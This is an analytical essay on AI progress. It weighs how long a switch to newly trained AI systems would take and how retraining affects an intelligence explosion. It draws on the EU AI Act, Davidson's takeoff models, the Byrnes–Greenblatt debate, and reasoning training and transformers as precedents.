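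The law therefore treats a model trained from scratch as a new model, but not one to which its own lab adds continual learning, however much the lab spends. An outside company that repeated DeepSeek's sparse-attention retrofit, which used roughly 6% as many tokens as the original model's pretraining, would fall far below the one-third mark. So would one that added continual learning for a thousandth of the original compute, even if the effect was dramatic. The Commission could still apply the underlying test of a significant change, since the share of compute is only an indication, but a compute threshold alone would miss a powerful addition that uses little compute.

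It may also be unclear who counts as having modified a private copy. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's online service, the European Commission says the answer may depend on who controls the weights. Its interpretation, set out in *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, isn't legally binding but will guide enforcement, which since 2 August 2026 can include fines.

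Separate rules cover AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment and medicine. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for most of these uses and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that these rules compare a changed system with the version that passed its original assessment. A change the assessment anticipated is generally acceptable, and the law makes some allowance for systems that continue to learn. But if a supplier replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer one, the tool may need a new assessment.

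CERRE also describes how improving one AI system can make another less reliable. A hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards, and the second uses the first one's risk scores to set its alarms. The supplier of the first system retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable even though the monitoring system hasn't changed. A careful hospital would test the two systems together before accepting the update, and again after every later one.

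## How long a switch to newly trained systems would take

Developing a new kind of system and training it from random weights might take many years, most of them spent working out what to train. The full-size training run takes about three months for today's largest models, and the public may hear nothing about it until the lab releases the result.

A switch has five stages. Researchers have to find a design, show that it works at small scale, adapt it to a large cluster of chips, do the full training run, and then post-train, test and release the model.

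### From an idea to a product

Nobody can say how long the first stage will take. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander falls back on a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, by which the best guess for how much longer something will last is how long it has lasted already. If a field has gone $A$ years since its last advance of a given size, the chance of waiting at least $t$ more years for the next is

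$$\frac{A}{A+t}$$

Alexander estimates the wait for the next big advance from the time since the last one. Large language models appeared nine years ago, so the median wait for something equally important is another nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. He treats these as upper bounds because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and he expects even faster growth once AI can contribute to the research. But the estimates use no information about the problem itself, and the next big advance may not supply the missing ingredient. Byrnes, who expects that ingredient to be an algorithm like the one in the cortex, guessed in 2025 that general AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

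A long search doesn't make the switch itself gradual. If the search takes 15 years and the other four stages take one, people will use slowly improving language models for 16 years and then see something else replace them.

HOPE, Google's design with fast and slow weights, has reached the second stage. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the HOPE model with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens needed about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A run of $10^{27}$ operations would be more than a million times larger. A lab is unlikely to risk that increase in one step, but it could get there in three steps of about 100 times each. A cluster that needs 90 days for the full run could finish the last test before it, which would use about 1% of the compute, in less than a day. The pace of these tests therefore depends much less on computing power than on how quickly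 the lab can find out why a larger version fails and fix it.

Small tests can also understate how much a new design would help at larger scale. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) discusses innovations that help more as training runs grow. In his example, which uses invented numbers, splitting a network into experts saves 10% of the compute in a run of $10^{20}$ operations but makes a run of $10^{25}$ four times as efficient. A researcher testing at about HOPE's size might drop the idea because the gain was small. If a lab did scale it up, the benefit would be much larger than the first tests suggested. Dependence on scale can therefore delay a new design and make its arrival more abrupt, although a lab that tests at several sizes should see the benefit growing.

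Alexander thinks the third stage will be quick this time. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, he writes, and the industry has since built the computing power. A lab willing to bet on a new design in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute for a model the size of a human brain. But scaling up takes more than computing power. The LessWrong user gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years before 2026. OpenAI had more computing power than almost anyone and was working with a familiar kind of model, so an unfamiliar design could easily cause as much trouble.

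According to outside estimates cited by gw, the largest training runs take three to four months. Release can then take another three to four months, as it did for Anthropic's Mythos. A new kind of system might need longer, because labs developed their post-training methods, safety tests and serving software for language models.

If a lab spent three months adapting a design that had done well in small tests, three months training it, and four months on post-training, testing and release, the switch would take ten months, compared with a few weeks of training for a retrofit like DeepSeek's. Customers wouldn't see most of that work. They would see the model get much better from one day to the next, as they would if the lab had added to the old model.

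### Retraining every generation

One switch needs only one full training run. The delay could matter much more if AI systems take over AI research and each generation designs the next, because every generation would need its own run. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson asks whether progress would still accelerate once AI fully automates AI research and, if so, how much retraining would slow it.

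Davidson measures software progress in doublings, each of which lets a lab get the same capability from half as much computation. Better software makes AI researchers more capable, which speeds up progress. He roughly estimates that, ignoring retraining, software must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. The true figure could be as low as two or higher than ten.

With retraining, the lab must halve both research time and training time in each cycle to double the pace of progress. The first five doublings halve the research time. The lab uses a sixth to halve the training time, by training an equally smart model with half the computation rather than a smarter model in the same time. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

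Retraining adds one to the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles, so it matters most when progress would otherwise have been explosive. The extra doubling adds 10% if software would otherwise have had to double ten times, but 100% if it would have had to double only once. The calculation assumes that research and training alternate, although in practice a lab keeps doing research while a model trains. It also assumes that a lab can spread a training run over enough chips that a run needing less computation also takes less time. If it can't, retraining could slow progress much more.

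Davidson also built two simple spreadsheet models, with less reassuring results. Both begin on the day a lab finishes training the first AI that can do all of the lab's research. The training run took 100 days and $10^{29}$ operations. If the amount of AI labour stayed at its first-day level, software would double in 35 days, about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The lab then uses its training cluster for further improvement. In one spreadsheet, all the compute goes into finding better algorithms, which take effect at once. In the other, half goes into research and half into continually retraining the AI.

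The version without retraining can be checked with a short formula. Let $x$ be the number of software doublings so far, $T$ the time the first would take at the starting pace, and $N$ the number needed to double the pace. Progress then runs at $2^{x/N}/T$ doublings per unit of time, and the total time until the model's capability becomes infinite is

$$\int_0^\infty T\,2^{-x/N}\,dx = \frac{TN}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,TN$$

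Infinity here just means that the model is no longer realistic, since some physical limit would come first. With $T = 35$ days and $N = 3$, the formula gives 151 days, which matches the spreadsheet's five months. The table shows Davidson's results for three values of $N$, with a shorter $T$ of about half a month in the last row.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day first run | With retraining, after a 30-day first run |
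|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In the middle row, retraining lengthens the explosion from five months to 16 if the first training run took 100 days, or to ten if it took 30. Retraining slows progress because it takes half the compute away from research, and because better algorithms improve only the training done after their discovery, while the AI's ability depends on all its training so far. If the first run took 100 days, total training reaches only 1.6 times its original amount after 60 days and 2.5 times after 100. A shorter first run causes less delay because there is less old training, so new training exceeds it sooner.

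Even this version is less demanding than retraining from scratch, because the AI builds on its earlier training. The 16-month figure therefore describes something closer to continued pretraining than to training a series of entirely new systems, which would presumably take longer. Ege Erdil, another researcher, made a version in which the lab must train each new model from scratch.

### Why 20% in one model becomes threefold in the other

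The two analyses differ in how long training runs are when the explosion starts. In early 2025, a run took about three months and frontier models came out one to two years apart, so training took up between an eighth and a quarter of the time between models. If research then became ten times as fast overnight, one to two years of research would take five to ten weeks, but the next run would still take three months, so training would become the larger part of the cycle. The spreadsheets describe this case.

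In the theoretical analysis, research speeds up gradually and labs shorten their training runs along the way. By the time research is ten times as fast, runs are short and hold progress back much less. Davidson concludes that the more suddenly AI research is automated, the more retraining slows progress. If a newly trained system unexpectedly took over research, its own arrival would be sudden, but its first few successors would have to wait for long training runs, because labs would have had no reason to shorten them.

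Davidson says the versions of his model without retraining suit additions to an existing AI system, such as better prompts, better use of tools, software that lets a model act as an agent, cheaper ways of running a model and perhaps fine-tuning. In his model, AI improves about three times as fast through additions as through continual training. But this comparison assumes that additions can keep improving the same old model indefinitely. If they can't, a lab has to train a new one anyway. Labs will most likely make additions while a new base model trains, and Davidson notes that additions could allow a faster takeoff than his retraining figures suggest.

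This all assumes that AI improving AI accelerates progress. In *Updates from METR report* (November 2026), Davidson wrote that AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views. He still thought such a shortage could come later and that an intelligence explosion was "far from inevitable". A shortage would also make retraining more expensive, since training runs and experiments compete for the same chips.

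### Two weeks on very few chips

Byrnes expects the late stages of a switch to go much faster than any of this. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that getting from a new design that looks clearly relevant to general AI to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over a period of zero to two years. By his account, the same progress with language models takes millions of person-years of research in the AI 2027 scenario. His two estimates are consistent, since 15 people could do 30 person-years of work in two years and 100 people could do it in less than four months. At the low end, a single training run could take a system past both points within a week.

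Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work that remains once a new design can do something language models can't. He thinks most of the work comes before that point, so his estimate is compatible with a search lasting decades.

Byrnes expects training from random weights to the level of an adult human to take perhaps a couple of weeks. He also guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough to run such a system at human speed, and even to train it, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. But at human speed, training would take about 20 years, as long as a person takes to grow up. Finishing in two weeks means going about 520 times as fast, so he must be assuming several hundred such chips working in parallel or a much more efficient algorithm. He expects researchers to do the engineering for this speedup early, arguing that nobody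 would sit through a year-long run if a few months' work could make it much shorter.

On these assumptions, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and it might become superintelligent before any provider deployed it. Its developers wouldn't need revenue to pay for data centres, and engineers preparing the current version for customers could instead be making the next one much better.

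The existing data centres make a short run plausible even if Byrnes is far too optimistic about efficiency. Greenblatt's estimate of the computation a human brain does in a lifetime is $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A cluster that does $10^{27}$ operations in 90 days would get through that many in

$$90 \text{ days} \times \frac{3 \times 10^{23}}{10^{27}} = 0.027 \text{ days} \approx 39 \text{ minutes}$$

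An algorithm that needed 1,000 times as much computation as the brain would take 27 days, which is still shorter than a present-day run.

This holds only if the lab can spread the work over the whole cluster. That is easy with language models because the order of their training text matters little, so thousands of chips can process different passages at the same time and combine their corrections to the model. A system that learned like a person would build each lesson on earlier ones, so a single learner would have to run about 400,000 times as fast as a human to fit 30 years of experience into 39 minutes. A lab could instead give many copies different experiences at the same time, but it would then have to merge what they learned, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

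The new system would also need time to gain experience. It can read text or practise in a simulation as fast as its chips allow, but a business negotiation takes weeks however fast one of the parties thinks. Byrnes partly answers this by saying that a superintelligence, in his sense, must be able to work things out but needn't know everything when training ends. It could spend a day studying an unfamiliar subject and end up knowing more about it than any expert. This would remove most of the delay for subjects that people can learn from books and software, but a system that arrived suddenly might still take months to become good at jobs that require practice with other people.

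### How much computing power the first version needs

Greenblatt doubts that the first successful version would run on so few chips. He gives a 3% chance to a small team leaping to superintelligence in under two weeks, which is almost exactly Byrnes's scenario. He expects new designs to succeed first with a great deal of compute, because a large cluster can make up for a crude algorithm long before researchers have refined it. He expects someone to train a less efficient system on a far bigger cluster, and automate large parts of AI research with it, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

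Byrnes argues that progress would be gradual only if something let a new design do impressive things but kept it from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think what that would be. If researchers did get stuck, he says, they could look for the missing details in about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

Greenblatt argues that matching the brain's computational efficiency would take a lot of research. Even a simple core idea can take a long time to develop into a good system. He points out that the central ideas behind modern language models would fit into a 30-page guide, yet developers needed many years to get from those ideas to present systems.

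The speed of the switch depends heavily on how much computing power the new design needs when it first works. Byrnes uses DeepMind's Go program AlphaZero as his model, because getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work and getting it far beyond took little more. Greenblatt estimates that going far beyond that level takes 30 to 300 times as much computation as reaching it. This is no obstacle for a system that reaches a skilled human's level on one gaming GPU, because 300 GPUs are easy to buy. A system that needs two weeks on the world's largest cluster to reach that level would need between 14 months and more than 11 years on the same cluster to go far beyond it, unless researchers improve the algorithm or someone builds a bigger cluster.

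Alexander and Byrnes also disagree about who would be involved. If the first version needs a data centre, only a few companies can train it, and they already sell language models. Alexander expects them not to risk a new approach while the old one keeps improving. A full training run on an unproven design would occupy a cluster for three months, when the lab could be using it to improve its main product. This reluctance slows the middle stages of a switch but doesn't lengthen the training run itself. It could also make the change more sudden, because some designs would already have done well in small tests by the time a large cluster became available. In Byrnes's scenario, the reluctance of large labs hardly matters, since researchers elsewhere could train the system without them.

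### A year of faster pretraining

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave outsiders their first good look at how quickly a leading lab can replace its base models. It reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

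At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' method, that puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, although the gain was spread over several models. Some of the apparent jump may be catching up, because the earlier trend was unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

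Post-training and tools can't produce this kind of gain, because it is measured on the base model before either is added. OpenAI must therefore have pretrained several better base models in less than a year, so having to pretrain again clearly didn't make its progress slow. But as far as outsiders know, these were all large language models. The data are therefore evidence of how fast a lab can repeat the later stages with a kind of system it understands, and much weaker evidence of how fast it could switch to a new kind.

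The acceleration, gw suggests, came from accumulated work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply those two years of ideas together and put previously unusable computing power to work. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would then leave time for one or two more large training runs, perhaps overlapping.

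If gw is right, the need for a new base model first delayed progress and then made it abrupt. Improvements that depend on pretraining reach users only when a new run succeeds, so steady research can produce long flat stretches and sudden rises. An addition to an existing model can reach users as soon as it works. gw presents the delay as the leading explanation for the abrupt progress but doesn't claim to have proved it. The METR data are also consistent with a lasting acceleration in which AI does more of the research. The next few base models should help show which explanation is right, because progress would slow once the accumulated ideas were used up.

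The measurement has weaknesses too. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and that a change in how its models divide text into tokens may affect the comparison. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models became far more useful between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their loss hardly changed, so three years of large gains came mostly from work on top of pretraining.

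### What a delayed run costs

At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher.

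The delay matters so little because Anthropic's research continues. The company can apply everything it learns in the extra six weeks to the training run, so the resulting model should be better than the one it would otherwise have trained. Meanwhile, it can keep improving its existing models. On this forecast, the date of any one training run has little effect on how fast AI advances, as long as research doesn't have to wait for the run to finish.

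Delays that recur in every generation matter more. The forecasters modelled a waiting period between developing a model and using it for AI research. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a takeoff, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. That is several times the effect of the six-week delay, because each generation of AI researchers would start work on its successor later.

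Compulsory retraining resembles the 60-to-90-day waiting period, since a large training run takes about as long. Both results agree with Davidson's model that waiting in every cycle slows an explosion, though the delay is far shorter than the 11 months in his main example. His example starts with research already fully automated and moving ten times as fast as in 2025. The forecasters start their waiting period earlier, when people still do some of the research and waiting for successors slows progress less.

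The two-to-three-day estimate applies to a lab whose models improve steadily. It wouldn't apply to the first full-size training run of a new kind of system meant to do something no existing model could do. Delaying that run by six weeks would delay the new capability by nearly six weeks, minus any time the lab saved by using a better design.

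## What earlier ingredients did to the pace of progress

Earlier advances have taken both routes. Developers first added reasoning training, which teaches a language model to work through a problem at length before it answers, as an extra stage on existing models. The transformer replaced an older kind of network, so developers had to train it from random weights. Within months, reasoning training raised test scores by about as much as a year of earlier progress had, and progress stayed faster afterwards. The transformer's advantage was eventually larger, but much of it appeared only as computing power grew.

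### From idea to product

| | Reasoning training | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Those of finished base models | Random |
| Idea in public | 2022, when researchers showed that models solve more problems if they write out the steps | June 2017 |
| First strong result | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | The 2017 paper itself, in translation |
| Rivals' versions | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025; Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT, 2018 |
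| In a mass-market product | September 2024, in ChatGPT | 2019, inside Google Search; 2022, as ChatGPT |

The recipe for reasoning training looks simple in hindsight, but o1-preview came a year and a half after GPT-4. Once OpenAI showed that reasoning training worked, rivals did the same in less than six months because they already had base models to apply it to.

The transformer worked straight away. On a standard English-to-German test, it beat the best earlier systems by more than two points on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. Google's researchers trained their best English-to-French model in three and a half days on eight GPUs. Networks in 2017 were so small that training a new one from random weights took little computing, so the transformer's early success is poor evidence about how long a switch would take now.

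OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, five years after the transformer was introduced, but it had been selling access to GPT-3, a large transformer, since 2020. ChatGPT added a chat interface and post-training with human ratings to a later model of the same family, and it drew wide public attention. The best-known event in the transformer's history was therefore an addition to an existing model.

### How reasoning training works

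The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, writing out its reasoning each time. DeepSeek's method then compares each attempt with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ reached the right answer and 0 if it didn't. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failures less likely, so nobody has to write out a good solution. Over many problems, the model learns to write longer chains of reasoning, check its work and abandon approaches that aren't working.

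### What it was worth in compute

Researchers often express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain. If the new method matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the training compute, the gain is 10.

In 2023 Tom Davidson and three colleagues used this measure in a survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It covered additions to finished models, such as tools, better prompts and software that picks the best of several answers. Most of the additions improved benchmark scores more than training with five times the compute would have, and some improved them more than training with twenty times the compute would have. Fine-tuning, when an addition involved it, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

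Those gains applied to different tasks, so multiplying them would be a mistake. Gains can overlap even on a single task. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) combined several improvements to how language models are built and trained. The total gain was a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since made a similar estimate for reasoning training. Its researchers fitted a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for one company's ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. On a test of PhD-level science questions, o1 did as well as an ordinary model would have with about nine times the compute of GPT-4o. Estimates for other tests and models ranged from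 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of about 10. But the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts.

About half of this gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. For a total gain of 10, that means a factor of about three from each. Longer thinking takes extra computing power for every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it, so a provider that switched it on for every user would need far more computing power to serve them, even if adding the capability took little training.

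### The size of the jump

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model in June 2024. Six months later, o1 scored 142.7. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training improved by six points a year, so they would have taken 2.1 years to gain those 12.7 points. By AI Impacts' method, which subtracts the half-year that passed, this was a jump of about 1.6 years of progress.

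The size of the jump depends on the baseline. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The jump equals 1.1 years of progress at the earlier rate but only four months at the later one. All of these figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

DeepSeek's models offer a closer before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1, built on the same base model, less than four weeks later. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. That 6.6-point gain equals about a year of progress at the rate of models without reasoning training. The effect of reasoning training may have been larger, because DeepSeek had already used an earlier version of R1 to help train V3.

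### Which tasks improved

Reasoning models brought widespread but uneven improvement. When Epoch AI compared them with ordinary models across its collection of benchmarks, about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Scores rose a great deal in competition mathematics but very little in guessing where a photograph was taken or writing fiction. OpenAI reported little improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing, which is close to the work Patel wanted help with.

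Reasoning training needs answers a computer can check, which probably explains part of this divide but not all of it, because reasoning models also did better on a test of creative, open-ended answers. A similar divide was still visible two years later. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

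A model's skill varies even among subjects with checkable answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### A faster trend

The change in the rate of progress has mattered more than the initial jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of them, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

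One of the three is METR's time horizon. To calculate it, METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each AI model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\theta$ is the model's ability and $a$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. The people in the comparison are new to the task, like freelancers or new employees.

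In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

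The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Comparisons between years have a different problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. METR's early estimates put GPT-4 at about five minutes and o1 at about 40, so models crossed most of this range just as reasoning training arrived. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from the tasks. This can't explain the growth since then, because the tasks are now much longer.

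The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into a time horizon, measured in hours of human work, and finds that it doubled steadily about every five months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon did triple in the three months before o1-preview, from 1.9 hours to 6.2, but o4-mini had reached only 8.4 hours seven months later. On this test, reasoning training seems to have made some progress come sooner without changing the long-run rate.

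### Whether reasoning training caused the acceleration

The dates don't fit perfectly. Epoch AI estimates that its index accelerated in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and that METR's time horizon accelerated in October. Labs may have been using more reinforcement learning in ordinary models before they released any reasoning models. The April date may also be wrong, since the index is very uncertain for models from before 2023.

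Later data have a different problem, which is that AI began to speed up AI research. METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled is also uncertain. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that the speedup may have begun for a mixture of reasons.

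Ending the comparison in October 2025 avoids most of this problem. Between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 13.7 points, or about 13 a year, which is twice the rate of models without reasoning training. From then until June 2026, it rose at about 18 points a year. These rates depend on single models whose scores are uncertain by several points, but they suggest that reasoning training came with a faster trend before automation could have added much. Davidson also attributes part of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning making progress easier.

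### A test of the overhang argument

Reasoning training was also a test of what happens when a new method arrives while labs have spare compute. A lab that spends 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining can increase that spending a hundredfold and only double its total bill. Under the simplest version of the overhang argument, the first success should have led quickly to a much larger one.

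Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes having seen reasonably strong arguments that implied a time horizon of perhaps eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about two hours and 17 minutes. At that year's doubling time of about 135 days, reaching eight hours would take another eight months. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had included no very large jumps, despite the extra spending on reinforcement learning.

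Instead, the spare compute led to a faster rate of progress. Labs needed time to write suitable problems, build software to check the answers and learn to run the training at a larger scale. A method for continual learning could face similar delays, particularly if it also needs new kinds of data.

Progress that depends on spare compute should slow when that compute runs out. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of labs' compute. By November there was little sign of a slowdown, but AI's growing contribution to research could be hiding one.

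### The transformer's growing lead

Before the transformer, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, so each step can't start until the previous one finishes. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers estimated that the gap was about 77 times at the amounts of compute used in 2017.

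The gap grows because the two kinds of network improve with compute at different rates. If $L$ is the prediction error and 1.9 is the part that no amount of training can remove, each network roughly follows

$$L - 1.9 = k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants for that kind of network. If the transformer's exponent is $\alpha_T$ and the LSTM's is a smaller $\alpha_L$, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows in proportion to $C^{\,1-\alpha_L/\alpha_T}$. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, Gundlach and colleagues calculate, the gain rises by about 63% a year even if nobody has another idea. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles it.

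At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from LSTMs brought an estimated 352-fold gain. A 2022 correction to how labs balanced model size against the amount of training text brought another 3.7-fold gain. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, and more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs. Some improvements don't grow with scale. Epoch AI, for example, classes layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, as equally useful in small and large models.

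If the estimates are roughly right, the transformer's effect was gradual largely because compute grew gradually. A lab with 2023's data centres in 2017 could have gained most of the benefit as soon as it learned to train a large transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case, in which a better algorithm helps only to the extent that there is enough training compute to exploit it. Labs now have far more compute, so a successor to the transformer may take effect faster than the transformer did.

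Nobody can measure the transformer's jump in capability the same way as reasoning training's, because METR's series begins in 2019 and Epoch AI's index in December 2021, so neither shows the trend before the switch to transformers. Compute allows a rough comparison. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a 77-fold gain from the transformer equals about three years of growth, and the 10-fold gain from reasoning training equals 1.6 years. Yet Epoch AI thinks reasoning training may have been worth more than the transformer on the benchmarks it used. Which gain is larger depends on whether one measures text prediction or problem solving, and at what scale.

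### Byrnes's sceptical reading

Epoch AI once estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that this apparently steady progress is mostly an artifact of how it is measured. If the transformer's lead over LSTMs were ten times as large in 2025 as in 2018, the usual method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even if nobody had improved them.

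Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer, better learning algorithms have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs about \$73 to train, compared with roughly \$43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from four factors multiplied together: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data.

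Other estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and finds that the compute needed falls about 60-fold a year. Much of the disagreement is probably about what to count. A small model can learn from a larger one's output, but its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Byrnes classifies such gains as improvements in data rather than in learning algorithms.

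Byrnes thinks this history suggests that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do. Most of the benefit of a better approach would therefore arrive soon after they switched to it, which supports his expectation of a sudden takeoff. He calls this weak evidence. His total also leaves out reasoning training, the most relevant precedent for adding a missing capability. He lists it among the important changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency.

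### Two cases chosen in hindsight

People remember the transformer and reasoning training because both succeeded. In 2014 DeepMind built the neural Turing machine, a network with an external memory it could read and write, but it never displaced ordinary networks. A fair estimate of how new ingredients affect progress would include many such disappointments. The two successes are better evidence of how a working ingredient spreads than of how likely the next one is to work.

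The choice of benchmarks also favours reasoning training, because researchers prefer tests that a computer can mark, and those are also the tasks that labs can use for reinforcement learning. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based forecasts with data on research work inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's.

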